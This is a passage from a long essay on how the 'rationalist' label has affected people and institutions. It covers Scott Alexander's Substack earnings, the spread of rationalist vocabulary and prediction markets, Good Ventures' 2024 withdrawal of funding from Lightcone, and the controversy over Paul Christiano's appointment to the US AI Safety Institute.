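The article introduced the word "Rationalists" to a national readership with very unflattering associations. But the label doesn't explain Alexander's largest loss, which was his job. He left it before the article appeared because he expected publicity under his own name, and a psychiatrist with a hugely popular blog about chess might have had similar trouble with patients. The damage from the word itself would have fallen mostly on other people who used it, and Alexander apologised to them for the "collateral damage".

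One lasting harm was distrust of reporters. When ZMD told friends about meeting Metz, some replied that it was fine to talk to journalists, but not to him. This distrust is awkward for people who want to warn the public about AI, since Metz covers technology for one of the most widely read newspapers in the country. He wrote about rationalists again in August 2025, in an article about the Lighthaven campus. In *My Interview With Cade Metz on His Reporting About Lighthaven*, ZMD (2025) objected that the article pushed the comparison with religion too hard.

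### Subscribers and money

Alexander described his arrangement with Substack in a March 2021 post on Astral Codex Ten. Substack had predicted he would earn much more than he thought possible. When he didn't believe it, the company offered to pay him a percentage of the predicted sum in advance for the first year, in return for the same percentage of his subscription revenue. By March subscribers were paying slightly more than predicted, so he would have earned more without the advance. He kept his figures private, but Yglesias, who had a similar deal, expected to keep $380,000 that year and would have made $775,000 without the advance.

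In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 157* (2021), Alexander said he was overwhelmed by the amount of money and asked people to subscribe only if they could definitely afford it. The newsletter's *Subscrive Drive '25 + Free Unlocked Posts* (2025) reports that a burst of paying subscribers arrived when the newsletter opened and the *Times* covered it. Their number grew slowly for a year, fell every year from 2022 as early supporters left or their credit cards expired, and had begun to level out by 2025.

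The clearest figures are in Astral Codex Ten's *Subscrive Drive 2024 + Free Unlocked Posts* (2024). Alexander was gaining about 20,000 free subscribers a year while losing about 500 paying ones. He put the loss at roughly 10%, which implies about 5,000 paying subscribers. At the full price of $10 a month, they would bring in around $600,000 a year before Substack's share, though some pay a reduced rate of $2.50.

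Alexander thought Astral Codex Ten kept losing paying subscribers because he had asked Substack to remove the pop-ups that remind readers to pay. Embarrassment about rationalists is a poor explanation for the decline, since people ashamed of the newsletter would be unlikely to sign up for the free version in such numbers. The newsletter tracker Reletter ranks it third among Substack's free science publications. In November 2026 Astral Codex Ten was still running its annual book review contest, with at least thirteen finalists.

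The newsletter launched within weeks of the *Times* article, so it's hard to know how much the dispute contributed to this success. But Alexander had spent ten years building an audience of tens of thousands, and Substack's forecast turned out to be about right. He could probably have made a good living there without the dispute, if someone had persuaded him to try.

### Writers from the community

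Alexander considers himself part of the rationalist community. In 2019 he wrote in *Some Clarifications On Rationalist Blogging* that he still thought rationalists were great and wasn't trying to distance himself from them. But he compared his blog to a church picnic, where anyone could come and nobody should expect the discipline of a monastery. He also doubted that studying rationality had much practical use for people who were already clever, had good intuitions and knew their field. His newsletter still has Bayes' theorem as its motto, followed by "all the rest is commentary".

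Mowshowitz brought the community's style to the news. He writes very long round-ups of AI developments for his own newsletter, and his posts also appear on LessWrong, so readers can see his connection with the community whatever he calls himself. That connection probably helps him with people who want to know what rationalists think of a new model, but people who already distrust rationalists can also find it easily.

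Kelsey Piper took a similar outlook into a conventional newsroom. When Metz's article appeared, she worked for Future Perfect, a section of Vox that Yglesias described as inspired by rationalism. He also called her a rationalist, though that doesn't show what she calls herself. Metz had interviewed her, and wrote that she wanted him to "somehow prove statistically which side was right" about the blog. Piper gave ZMD a different account, saying that she and Metz had been discussing whether Slate Star Codex led readers to right-wing extremism, and that she had suggested ways to check, such as comparing the blog's reader surveys with surveys of other groups or looking at traffic to right-wing sites.

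Piper's suggestions were sensible, though none could have settled the matter. A survey of current readers, for example, would miss people who had become extremists and stopped reading. Still, she was asking what evidence would distinguish a true claim from a false one, which is the question LessWrong trains people to ask. In Metz's version, this sounds like an eccentric demand. Being known as a rationalist didn't keep Piper out of mainstream media, since she worked at Vox, but it gave a reporter an easy way to place her on one side of a dispute.

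### Borrowing without joining

Yglesias has assigned specific probabilities to his predictions so that he could later check how wrong he was, a practice he called "a rationalist idea". If a writer gives ten events a 70% chance each, about seven of them should happen. If only four do, the writer was probably overconfident. Overconfidence is hard to establish when a columnist writes that something "could well" occur.

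He wrote that he was neither "a fully on-board rationalist" nor a diehard fan of Slate Star Codex. The name "rationalist" had confused him at first because he knew it from college philosophy classes. He thought Alexander was too detached from politics. He had picked up a forecasting habit from the rationalists, but he saw little use in arguments about human extinction, the subject that mattered most to many of them, when everything depended on whether the chance was 0.1% or 0.001%.

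Yglesias could be generous to the community at little risk because he had an established readership and belonged to a different circle. Other participants in the argument over the *Times* article were more guarded. Greer complained that they all felt compelled to "declare their loyalties" before getting to the point, and he put his own declaration in a footnote. These declarations suggest that it mattered where a writer stood on the rationalists, although defenders of the *Times* had loyalties to declare too.

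Tyler Cowen, an economist and blogger, borrowed from the rationalists and teased them about their name. According to Yglesias, Cowen praised the community but said he would approve of it more if its members called themselves "the irrationality community". Yglesias also said that Ezra Klein and Ross Douthat read Slate Star Codex and that David Brooks had quoted it in the *Times*. But reading or quoting a blog is weaker evidence of influence than adopting one of its practices, and a columnist may read it in order to disagree.

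Yglesias suggested a more practical example in Fast Grants, a programme that sent money quickly to scientists working on Covid-19. Its funders included Patrick Collison, the chief executive of the payments company Stripe, and the investor Paul Graham, who both read Slate Star Codex. Yglesias didn't think this was a coincidence. He may have been right, but wealthy people could easily have noticed during a pandemic that scientific funding was slow without reading a blog.

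Metz also pointed out to ZMD that OpenAI had mentioned Slate Star Codex in its published response to a lawsuit by Elon Musk. This supports Metz's view that powerful people took the blog seriously, though it doesn't show that Alexander changed any decision at OpenAI.

### Words and practices without a source

Rationalist vocabulary can also spread independently of any writer. In his essay *Rat Traps* (Asterisk, 2024), Sheon Han joked that somebody could sell a bingo card of rationalist words that had leaked into Silicon Valley, including "updating", "inferential distance", "ugh field", "orthogonal", "legibility" and "Bayesian".

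These words have different origins. "Inferential distance", the number of steps a speaker must explain before a listener can follow an argument, comes from Yudkowsky's essays. "Ugh field", the aversion people develop to a task they keep avoiding, is also a LessWrong coinage. But "orthogonal" is a standard mathematical term, and the political scientist James C. Scott made "legibility" famous in *Seeing Like a State*, his book about how governments simplify societies to control them. Someone who calls two problems orthogonal may have learned the word from a blog or in a linear algebra lecture.

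The word "priors" is even harder to trace. In Bayesian statistics, a prior is the probability assigned to a claim before seeing new evidence. In casual use, it has come to mean any assumption a person starts with. Greer used it this way when he said that Metz had very different priors from the people he wrote about. He credited the word to "the terminology of the rationalists", but statisticians had used it for decades before LessWrong existed. The rationalists may have helped bring it into political blogging, but using the word isn't proof that a writer learned anything from them.

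"Steelmanning" means constructing the best version of an opponent's argument before answering it, the opposite of attacking a straw man. Rationalists did a lot to popularise the word, but the practice is much older, and philosophers have long taught something close to it as the principle of charity. By 2021 even a defence of the *Times* could use the term. Newcomer's *Weekend reading* (2021) recommended Will Wilkinson's essay "Grey Lady Steel Man", whose title refers to the newspaper by its nickname.

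P(doom), a person's stated probability that AI causes extinction or something comparable, is closer to the rationalists' own concerns. The term uses standard probability notation and began as a joking abbreviation among people who often discussed the end of the world. By September 2026, it appeared in the news often enough that readers could encounter it without ever seeing LessWrong. Knuppel, then a senior at Dartmouth College, evidently found the phrase catchy enough to title an essay about prediction markets and gambling *p(doom)*.

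### Prediction markets

Prediction markets have spread further than any of these words. In a simple one, people trade a contract that pays a dollar if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. If the contract trades at 20 cents, the price implies that the event has about a 20% chance of happening. Traders who think the chance is higher have a reason to buy, which pushes the price up, so the price should come to reflect what many people know.

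Rationalists were early enthusiasts for prediction markets but didn't invent them. Economists at the University of Iowa ran one on the 1988 presidential election, and Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky's former co-blogger, was promoting them long before LessWrong opened. Alexander later wrote a regular column about prediction markets and predicted that they would revolutionise society.

Alexander had second thoughts about promoting prediction markets in Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* column of January 2026. Monthly trading had grown from millions of dollars to billions, but most of it was gambling. Sports made up 81% of the volume on Kalshi, one of the two leading markets, and 37% on its rival Polymarket, where people had staked $686,000 on how often Musk would tweet in a week. "Insofar as my advocacy helped make this possible, I am bad," Alexander wrote. He also blamed regulators for keeping normal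 restrictions on sports betting while letting prediction markets offer it freely, which he hadn't expected.

The markets had also produced the public probabilities Alexander wanted. During protests in Iran, one market gave a 20% chance that the country's supreme leader would lose power by the end of the month. Alexander found this useful but didn't "feel revolutionized". Most news reports didn't mention the figure. He wondered whether people hadn't caught on yet, or whether knowing a probability rarely changes what people do.

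Conditional prediction markets, the version that interests Alexander most, have hardly spread. They forecast what will happen under each option, such as how the economy will do if the Democrats or the Republicans win an election. Voters could in principle compare the two prices to pick the better party, but the comparison can mislead them. Alexander imagines a country with a 25% chance of striking oil, which would help the economy and make a Republican win more likely. In his example, Democratic policies always add three percentage points more to GDP than Republican ones, but the markets show a difference of only about 1.4 points. Because the Republicans are more likely to win if there is oil, the price for a Republican government includes some of the benefit of the oil.

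Alexander suggests a second pair of markets, where people bet on what the first pair's prices will be the day before the election. By then everyone will know whether there is oil, and in his example the difference is the correct three points. He admits that other hidden causes could still distort the result. Rationalists enjoy this kind of problem, but it has little to do with what most Kalshi customers want.

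### Han's complaint

Han, a sympathetic outsider, discovered rationalist blogs in 2015 and never went to a gathering. He found the writing by turns insightful, annoying and pompous, and regards it as a genre that emerged, showed promise, was imitated and declined. In its good years, amateurs without institutional support wrote long explanations of mathematics, decision theory and social life, along with book reviews that could be more substantial than those in established magazines.

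Alexander's admirers then copied his mannerisms. His posts sometimes began with an "epistemic status", a note on how confident he was in what followed. Han found this fresh until fans used it everywhere. He made the same complaint about invented terms, noisy numbers and a tone of laborious balance. The admirers also drew on the same few books and cited each other's blogs. Han compared them to a fandom in which everybody wants Alexander's approval.

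Han was hardest on Yudkowsky, who wrote the Sequences in his late twenties and, in Han's view, never outgrew their lecturing style. Han read a recent dialogue of about 7,700 words, then found a comment quoting the paragraph that summarised most of it. Part of his objection is that the style persuades poorly, because people resist arguments made in an unfamiliar dialect and familiar formulas no longer make even existing readers think. If he is right, the style may put off outsiders who have never heard the word "rationalist".

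Han also wrote that among liberals and progressives, admitting to reading this genre "can feel like a social misstep". One reason he gave was that people assume rationalists are libertarians, although only about 20% of Alexander's readers chose that label in his 2024 survey, compared with 35% who chose "liberal" and 30% who chose "social democratic". The more serious reason was that some self-described members engage respectfully with figures such as Nick Land, a philosopher associated with the far right, and outsiders then judge the whole community by them.

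Han's remark is one reader's impression, published in a magazine he called a welcome antidote to the genre's faults. Yglesias had recommended Alexander to a liberal audience during the *Times* controversy with no obvious ill effects. But the remark fits Aaronson's account of fearing ridicule, and it suggests that the embarrassment extends to people who have never considered calling themselves rationalists. Han also thought the quality of the genre's writing was in decline, at a time when Alexander was gaining thousands of free subscribers a year. Both can be true, since Alexander can remain popular even if his imitators are dull.

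### Did the ideas win?

The spread of rationalist vocabulary isn't enough to show that rationalist ideas succeeded while the name stayed niche. People would also have to be doing something differently, and have learned it from the rationalists rather than from the rationalists' own sources. Yglesias's predictions come closest to meeting this test, because he changed what he published and said where the idea came from.

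Even Yglesias could have come to these ideas by other routes. He placed *Superforecasting*, a book by the psychologist Philip Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner, in the rationalist "firmament", but Tetlock had been collecting and scoring experts' forecasts since the 1980s. The usual formula for scoring probabilities comes from a 1950 paper by the meteorologist Glenn Brier, and American weather forecasters have given the public a percentage chance of rain since the 1960s. The study of cognitive biases owes most to the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who began working together around 1969. The rationalists contributed by combining these ideas, explaining them to programmers and bloggers, and practising them in public. Han's description of the best of them as "highly serviceable retailers of knowledge" seems about right.

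The rationalists' strongest claim to originality is that Yudkowsky and his readers worried about superhuman AI when few other people did. But this worry doesn't seem to have spread mainly through popular writing. Yglesias admired the blog in 2021 but was still bored by extinction risk. By 2024 much of the public thought AI was dangerous without knowing who the rationalists were, and ChatGPT had probably done more to convince them than any essay. The community had a more direct effect on people in the AI industry. Han thought a careful reader of the blogs could almost watch Anthropic's founders come together as a group.

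Some of the community's other ideas have made little headway. Alexander urges people to give at least 10% of their income to effective charities, which Yglesias considered far more radical than anything the *Times* had objected to. He contrasted this with MacKenzie Scott's gifts of about $4.2 billion over four months of 2020 to 384 organisations, including American food banks and civil rights groups. Effective altruists would send more of the money to poor countries and neglected causes. Yglesias thought most Americans would rather billionaires gave as Scott did.

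The rationalists' rules for conversation have also drawn criticism. Yglesias described rationalists as deliberately switching off the part of the mind that "reads the room" so they can say what seems true without worrying about how it will sound. He thought journalists could use somewhat more of this, but he found it untenable when taken to the extreme, because most people also judge a statement by who is making it, when, and why. Readers who do this will see a remark about Charles Murray as a sign of whose side the writer is on, even in a post about truckers and basic income.

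## The loss of Good Ventures funding in 2024

Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, had an objection to rationalist manners similar to Yglesias's, but far more power to act on it. Good Ventures, the foundation he runs with his wife, Cari Tuna, was by far the largest donor to effective altruism. In 2024 it stopped funding work connected with the rationalist community. That probably cost the organisation behind LessWrong more than a million dollars a year, which is the closest available measure of the financial cost of being associated with rationalists.

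### What Good Ventures announced

Good Ventures gave most of its money on the advice of Open Philanthropy, whose staff investigated and recommended grants. In its 2024 statement, Good Ventures said that it would leave "a handful of sub-causes" and would not enter new fields in the near term. The sub-causes made up less than 5% of its yearly giving and less than 10% of any one field. Good Ventures said that rapid growth had "stretched us too thin" and that the decision was no reflection on the value of the grantees' work. It also said that Open Philanthropy's staff hadn't made the decision.

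The statement didn't list the sub-causes. In *An update from Good Ventures*, his post on the effective altruists' forum, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, Alexander Berger, gave one example: research on whether digital minds might deserve moral consideration. A reader added wild animals, farmed shrimp and other invertebrates, and gene editing. The think tank Rethink Priorities lost the funder behind much of its recent work on shrimp and insects. According to a reply in *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures...*, another foundation, the Navigation Fund, agreed to support its insect work through 2026, but its other projects on invertebrates and wild animals had no secure funding. Dislike of the rationalists can't explain the whole withdrawal, since work on shrimp has little to do with LessWrong.

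The account of how the funding loss affected rationalists comes mainly from Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure. In late 2024 he wrote in *The Lightcone is nothing without its people* that Open Philanthropy could no longer use Good Ventures money for projects that did almost any "rationality community building", even if this was a small part of an organisation's work and there was a strong case for funding the organisation on other grounds. He found the exact boundaries confusing, but Lightcone was clearly ineligible.

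### Moskovitz's reasons

Moskovitz spent hours answering questions under Berger's post. He said that money was less scarce than energy, attention and political influence, and that every field used up some of these. He gave insect welfare as an example, saying he had thought about it for a long time without becoming convinced that it was a better cause than chickens, cows or pigs. It didn't cost much, but there were more and more small areas like it, and he would rather somebody who felt strongly about insects took over.

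Habryka suspected that this was a polite way of saying that Moskovitz and Tuna objected to projects that harmed their public reputation or were "weird" in some other costly way. Moskovitz at first called this basically right, adding that such projects also imposed costs on the movement. When other readers described him as worried about public relations, he withdrew the answer and said that everyone had misunderstood it. He had mainly been agreeing that the projects were "weird" in other costly ways, and he considered "PR risk" too narrow a description of the stress and arguments that came with controversial grants.

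Even so, reputation clearly mattered to Moskovitz. He recalled that people in San Francisco still blamed Good Ventures for Chesa Boudin, a controversial district attorney, because of a 2019 grant to a group that supported Boudin in later years, though Moskovitz hadn't voted for Boudin himself. He had once proposed giving a large sum to an independent body that would choose its own grants, but his team told him, correctly in his view, that critics would hold him responsible for those grants too.

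Moskovitz also objected to how rationalists practiced "decoupling", their ideal of judging a claim separately from the person who makes it and from its usual associations. He thought it had turned into a "purity test", in which the community welcomed people with the most fringe opinions as long as they held at least one view that was both true and contrarian. Habryka replied that refusing to dismiss somebody on one subject because of their opinions on another was very different from welcoming them into the community. He thought rationalists were extremely selective about whom they respected.

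Moskovitz said he first tried to remove only the grants that caused trouble. This failed because he couldn't tell in advance which ones would, and he didn't trust Open Philanthropy's judgement enough to leave the choice to its staff. He therefore decided that he no longer wanted to be responsible for the community, "even if it seems to have positive EV" (expected value). In other words, he was willing to give up work that probably did more good than harm.

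Habryka called this a blacklist. He thought a funder who cared about AI risk should judge Lightcone by its effect on that risk. In a podcast interview, *Oliver Habryka on OpenPhil and GoodVentures*, he said Moskovitz had become more worried about his reputation around mid-2023 or early 2024. By his account, a project then had to be obviously safe for Moskovitz's reputation, because Open Philanthropy's staff had too little contact with Good Ventures to argue for exceptions. The hosts warned that the episode was one-sided because Open Philanthropy had declined to record its own and sent a written response instead.

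Despite their quarrel, both men said the new policy excluded a whole community, and Moskovitz granted that some of the excluded work was valuable. But he objected to whom rationalists make room for, and he would presumably have objected to the same behaviour under any other name. The association was damaging because one person's behaviour affected everyone in the community. A programmer who maintained LessWrong's servers and had never invited anyone to a conference belonged to the excluded community as much as the people who sent the invitations.

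### The Manifest conference

Many effective altruists connect the withdrawal with Manifest, a prediction market festival held in June 2024 at Lighthaven, Lightcone's campus in Berkeley. The Guardian reported soon afterwards that events there had given a platform to prominent people linked to scientific racism. It also said that the administrators of the bankrupt exchange FTX wanted almost $5 million back from Lightcone, alleging in court filings that Lightcone had used the money to buy the property.

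Attendees gave different accounts of Manifest 2024. Quillette's *Enemies of Free Thought* (2024) calls the Guardian's report shabby and describes a mathematics lecture, a lively debate about AI and a night market for rare objects. *My experience at the controversial Manifest 2024* (2024) also calls the Guardian's article flawed, but describes a group interested in race and intelligence who tested newcomers with euphemisms, such as a professed interest in "demographics", to find out who was receptive. The organisers admitted in *Why so many racists at Manifest* (2024) that they had invited "a handful of controversial speakers". They also reported that attendees gave an average answer of 9.0 out of 10 when asked whether they would recommend the festival to a friend. These accounts are compatible, since most people could have enjoyed the weekend while a noticeable minority wanted to talk about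 race and IQ.

In the forum discussion, one user asked Moskovitz who the people with fringe opinions were. The user thought it unfair to blame the rationalists if he meant Richard Hanania, a right-wing commentator whom critics of Manifest particularly objected to, because Manifest was hardly more a rationalist event than an effective altruist one. Moskovitz's reply named neither Hanania nor Manifest. He wrote that rationalists were the ones who actively made room for such things, even in "guest" spaces, and cited an unidentified forum post from the previous week as a stark example. Elsewhere he wrote that he was tired of waking up to find somebody he loathed on a platform he had paid for.

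Those remarks fit Manifest well, and he may have been thinking of it, but his readers inferred the connection. They also inferred that the conference was the last straw, a claim one forum user was still making in December 2025.

The dates also count against Manifest as the original cause. Open Philanthropy's *Lightcone Infrastructure General Support* (2023) records $2.96 million over two years, including a $370,000 "exit grant" for everything Lightcone did apart from LessWrong and some exploratory projects. So Open Philanthropy was already withdrawing from part of Lightcone's work the year before Manifest became an issue. The record gives no reason, but Habryka's impression was that the staff considered some of that work a waste of money. Manifest may still have hardened Moskovitz's view of the rationalists.

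### What Lightcone lost

The 2023 grant was worth about $1.5 million a year, or $1.3 million without the exit money. Open Philanthropy had reason to think the money was well spent. In 2020 it asked people who were doing good work in its fields what had helped them, and estimated how much various organisations had spent for each unit of impact. LessWrong had spent an estimated $46, compared with $88 for the careers charity 80,000 Hours and $273 for the Center for Applied Rationality. In a similar survey in 2023, about 40 people named LessWrong among the most important influences on them, and 45 named Yudkowsky's writing. Open Philanthropy chose the respondents, and people who came into the field through LessWrong would naturally credit it. Still, it is hard to conclude from these results that Good Ventures left because the site didn't work. Eli Rose, who had handled some of the grants at Open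 Philanthropy, later wrote that he thought LessWrong's influence had been strongly positive.

Besides Good Ventures, Lightcone had lost another large donor, the FTX Future Fund, a charity financed by Sam Bankman-Fried's exchange. After FTX collapsed, Lightcone agreed to a settlement in which it returned about half of what the fund had given it, and it spent another 15% on lawyers. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and an associated organisation provided $1.7 million for the settlement. Tallinn makes many of his donations through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. In exchange for the $1.7 million, he expected to withhold half of any donation it recommended for Lightcone until he had withheld $1.29 million.

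Habryka's rough arithmetic assumes that FTX, Good Ventures and Tallinn each provided a third of Lightcone's funding in 2022. The first two sources disappeared, and Tallinn withheld half of his share to recover an advance, leaving Lightcone with a sixth of its original funding. If the money Tallinn withheld is counted as part of the FTX loss, FTX accounts for about three-fifths of the total loss and Good Ventures for two-fifths. Lightcone, the rationalists' most important institution, apparently lost more money through its connection with a famous effective altruist than through Moskovitz's objections to rationalists.

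Lightcone cut its annual spending from $8 million to $3 million, though the higher figure came from a period when FTX was encouraging it to expand. In 2023 two cryptocurrency entrepreneurs, Vitalik Buterin and Jed McCaleb, gave $1 million each, and Scott Alexander gave $100,000. By late 2024 Lightcone had about $200,000 in the bank and needed $3 million for the next twelve months, so Habryka asked the public for the money.

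Lightcone says it needed $3.1 million in donations in 2025 and received almost exactly that from the public. About $1 million went to overdue mortgage interest on Lighthaven, a former hotel that Lightcone had bought for $16.5 million and renovated for about $6 million. The campus nearly covers its costs, with $3.2 million in revenue against $3.6 million in expenses in 2025. LessWrong has no comparable income. The site costs more than $1 million a year, and Habryka estimated that advertisements would bring in about $40,000.

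Lightcone needed about $2 million for 2026 and hoped for $3 million. Habryka expected to close the organisation and sell Lighthaven if it raised less than $1.4 million. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 413*, Alexander asked his readers to help and reminded them that Lightcone had also designed the website for *AI 2027*, a scenario of how superhuman AI might arrive. By June 2026, the donation page for Lightcone Infrastructure's *Our 2026 Fundraiser* showed $1,457,155 towards a goal of $2 million. That is barely above the $1.4 million threshold, though the page may not include donations made elsewhere.

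Not all of Lightcone's customers shared Moskovitz's reluctance to be associated with it. In October 2025 it built a website in a week for *Deciding to Win*, a report on how the Democratic Party should change. The report's team chose Lightcone because they thought it could do the job fastest and best, but asked it to publish a disclaimer saying that hiring it implied no support for its other activities or "philosophical views". That separation is harder for a donor to make, since a donation also pays for the other activities.

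### Should effective altruists keep their distance?

Effective altruists had been arguing about the rationalists for years, and the withdrawal made the argument more urgent. Those who wanted a separation mostly said that rationalists were too tolerant of racism and sexism. One forum user wrote that they felt less inclined to be part of effective altruism the more influence the Bay Area rationalists had on it. Others were concerned about reputation. Newspapers described Lighthaven as an effective altruist venue regardless of who funded it, so a speaker there could harm the reputation of an unrelated charity, such as one that bought mosquito nets. Moskovitz had seen the movement become less appealing to other funders and believed that this was related to the problems he described.

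Moskovitz also suggested that Habryka should treat the loss of his support as evidence about how the community looked to people it wanted to attract, and stop concluding that those people were wrong. Habryka accepted that he should change his mind to some extent, but thought Moskovitz had misjudged what attracts donors. He believed Buterin, McCaleb and Tallinn had become interested because people were willing to investigate strange questions, including the ones Good Ventures was abandoning. Moskovitz found this counterintuitive and thought a different approach might have built a much larger coalition. Neither could prove his view, though two of Habryka's three examples had just given Lightcone $1 million each.

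One forum post opposing separation argued that effective altruists who avoided the rationalist community would unintentionally neglect its habits of reasoning too. Its author imagined a conference organiser leaving out a talk on prediction markets because it sounded too rationalist, or a funder rejecting a website that taught reasoning because it was too hard to explain how the site differed from the rationalist community. A critic answered that effective altruists could learn to think clearly from the older tradition of scientific scepticism, which debunks psychics and quack medicine. The post's author looked for suitable material in that tradition and found a sceptics' podcast, but its host, Julia Galef, was also a rationalist who had co-founded the Center for Applied Rationality.

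The example also supports the other side. People can listen to Galef without going to Berkeley, and effective altruists can teach Bayes' theorem without paying for a conference. Many people belong to both movements, so members would keep mixing regardless of what their funders did.

Habryka's more serious objection was about honesty. He thought people working on a subject as difficult as AI have to follow arguments wherever they lead, which over a career will sometimes be somewhere embarrassing. He believed they would stop doing this if they learned that certain conclusions or friends could cost them their funding. He also warned Moskovitz that giving in to threats to his reputation would invite more of them. Someone who worked on animal welfare similarly said that the most cost-effective projects they knew, such as stunning shrimp before slaughter, had received money only because effective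 altruists used to be willing to look strange.

There is some evidence of this harm. Moskovitz said he hadn't intended his decisions to have a chilling effect, but he would trust Habryka's impression that they were having one and try to reduce it. He also said he would explain fewer of his decisions in future, because explanations gave people more to attack. He blamed effective altruists' habit of fighting over every concession, but saying less made the movement's largest donor harder to understand. Another commenter had already noticed that Open Philanthropy's public statements seemed more carefully crafted and less frank than before.

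Declining to fund something is not dishonest in itself, though, and Moskovitz was more open about his motives than most donors would be. The same commenter thought it healthy for projects to depend on people who fully believed in them. That seems right, but it would be more reassuring if several other donors had been as large as Moskovitz, and Berger himself called the reliance on one funder a structural risk.

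A few people asked whether the rationalists should be the ones to break with effective altruists, since sharing their goodwill and events with them had entangled the rationalists with Bankman-Fried. Lightcone's legal bills made this a fair question. A longtime effective altruist who had first posted on LessWrong in 2011 suggested that both movements would do best with some independence from each other, so that individuals could take what they found useful without having to answer for all of it.

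### Did AI safety lose money?

AI safety as a whole probably didn't lose money. Good Ventures said it wasn't leaving any field and generally planned to keep increasing its grants in its existing ones. Moskovitz wanted AI safety to get more of the foundation's attention. Longterm Wiki's *Dustin Moskovitz*, not a very reliable source, puts Open Philanthropy's 2024 spending on technical AI safety between $50 million and $64 million. LessWrong's $1.3 million a year would be 2% or 3% of that. A university laboratory with no ties to Berkeley lost nothing, and may have gained if Good Ventures spent the savings on similar work.

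Some of the other exclusions didn't last. In October 2025 Berger announced that Good Ventures was again open to research on digital minds, and would consider a wider range of proposals in right-of-centre AI policy and a few smaller areas case by case. He didn't mention rationality community building. Open Philanthropy changed its name to Coefficient Giving the following month. When Lightcone next asked for donations, it still couldn't get money from Coefficient Giving.

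Lightcone mostly replaced the Good Ventures money with donations from a large number of individuals. But not all of them gave money they would otherwise have spent on themselves. One AI alignment researcher gave Lightcone everything he had set aside that year for reducing the risk of human extinction, so other projects in the field went without his donation because of a dispute they had nothing to do with.

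Lightcone also did less to improve its grantmaking tools in 2025, largely because it couldn't pay for the development. These tools included software it had helped build that lets several donors and independent evaluators decide together how to divide a pool of money. The Survival and Flourishing Fund and others had used the software to distribute more than $100 million over five years. Habryka had wanted the tools to bring in new donors, so that AI safety would depend less on Good Ventures.

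## Two AI safety figures and the label: Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky

Moskovitz could act on his dislike of the rationalists because the money was his. In March 2024, some employees of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency for measurement and technical standards, reportedly had a similar objection to the hiring of Paul Christiano, but could do little except threaten to quit. Christiano, a technical AI researcher who has never campaigned as a rationalist and whose critics connected him with effective altruism, got the job. Yudkowsky, the person most closely identified with the word "rationalist", has never held a government post, but he published a bestseller in 2025, and in 2026 a US senator publicly presented him as one of "the leading AI experts".

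Christiano and Yudkowsky needed different things from different audiences, a year or two apart, and hardly anyone in either story used the word "rationalist". Comparing them therefore doesn't show that a label does less harm to people who accept it openly.

### The objection at NIST

The Biden administration created the US AI Safety Institute within NIST in November 2023. Christiano was well qualified to run its tests of AI models. From 2017 to 2021 he led alignment research at OpenAI, where he helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training a model on people's judgements of its answers. He then founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center and started a project, now the independent evaluator METR, to test companies' models for dangerous abilities. He has also posted on LessWrong for years, including a long list in 2022 of where he agreed and disagreed with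 Yudkowsky.

VentureBeat, a technology news site, reported that NIST staff and scientists had threatened to resign over Christiano's expected appointment. They feared that his association with effective altruism and longtermism would compromise the institute's objectivity. The decision reportedly came directly from Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, who oversees NIST. One source alleged that officials had rushed Christiano through the hiring process and that nobody had known about it until that day.

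The evidence for this is thin. VentureBeat relied on "at least two sources", unnamed but described as having first-hand knowledge. It didn't say how many people had threatened to resign, or whether the sources worked at NIST. Two unhappy employees would make the story true but would hardly justify the word "revolt" in its headline. Nobody produced a letter or spoke under their own name, and neither Raimondo nor Christiano had commented when the story came out. VentureBeat had also been reporting on a "widening web" of effective altruists in AI security, so anyone at NIST with this complaint would have known the outlet was interested in the subject.

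Still, some people at NIST probably did object. A threat to resign is a fairly specific thing to invent, and federal employees have good reasons to stay anonymous when they criticise a cabinet secretary's choice. There is no public sign that anyone resigned over it.

It's also unclear how much of the objection was to effective altruism. Part of it was to haste and secrecy, which would have annoyed people whoever the candidate was. In December, members of Congress from both parties had already criticised NIST for a lack of transparency over planned research grants for the institute, one of which might have gone to RAND, a think tank with its own ties to effective altruism. A hurried appointment from the same circle would have raised similar concerns.

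Another part was about what the institute should study. In VentureBeat, critics of effective altruism made the familiar argument that worry about a future catastrophe distracts people from bias, misinformation and other harms that AI already causes. A measurement scientist who believed this could have opposed Christiano for his research priorities, even without knowing any effective altruists.

Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists, the only outside expert VentureBeat quoted, considered Christiano "extremely qualified" for the institute's work on chemical, biological and nuclear threats. He wrote elsewhere that quick hiring should be celebrated because the president's order had set tight deadlines. But he understood why NIST's scientists were apprehensive, since they were used to careful measurement and the institute was asking them to evaluate "hypothetical risks". He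 hoped Raimondo would reconsider the appointment if it drove out some of the agency's best scientists.

The Commerce Department announced Christiano's appointment as head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute on April 16, 2024, about six weeks after the story, according to Akin Gump's *Commerce Department Announces New Leadership of US AI Safety Institute* (2024). His job was to design and run tests of the most advanced models, especially for abilities that could threaten national security. The department's press release, *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*, lists his research, his nonprofit and his degrees, but doesn't mention effective altruism.

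Reporters used a different label. The day after the announcement, SiliconANGLE's *Five new members added to the US AI Safety Institute* (2024) called Christiano an "AI 'doomer'" in its headline. It quoted a podcast from the previous year in which he had given a 50/50 chance of doom soon after AI reached human level, and a 10% to 20% chance of an AI takeover that killed many or most people. Reporters could call him a doomer based on his own estimates, without knowing about his friends or his reading.

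### Christiano since 2024

The institute fared worse than Christiano, for reasons that had little to do with him. After Donald Trump returned to office in 2025, his administration planned layoffs at NIST. Fortune (2025) warned that these might end the institute, since most of its staff were still on probation. It survived, but according to NIST, Raimondo's successor, Howard Lutnick, re-established it in June as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), dropping "safety" from its name.

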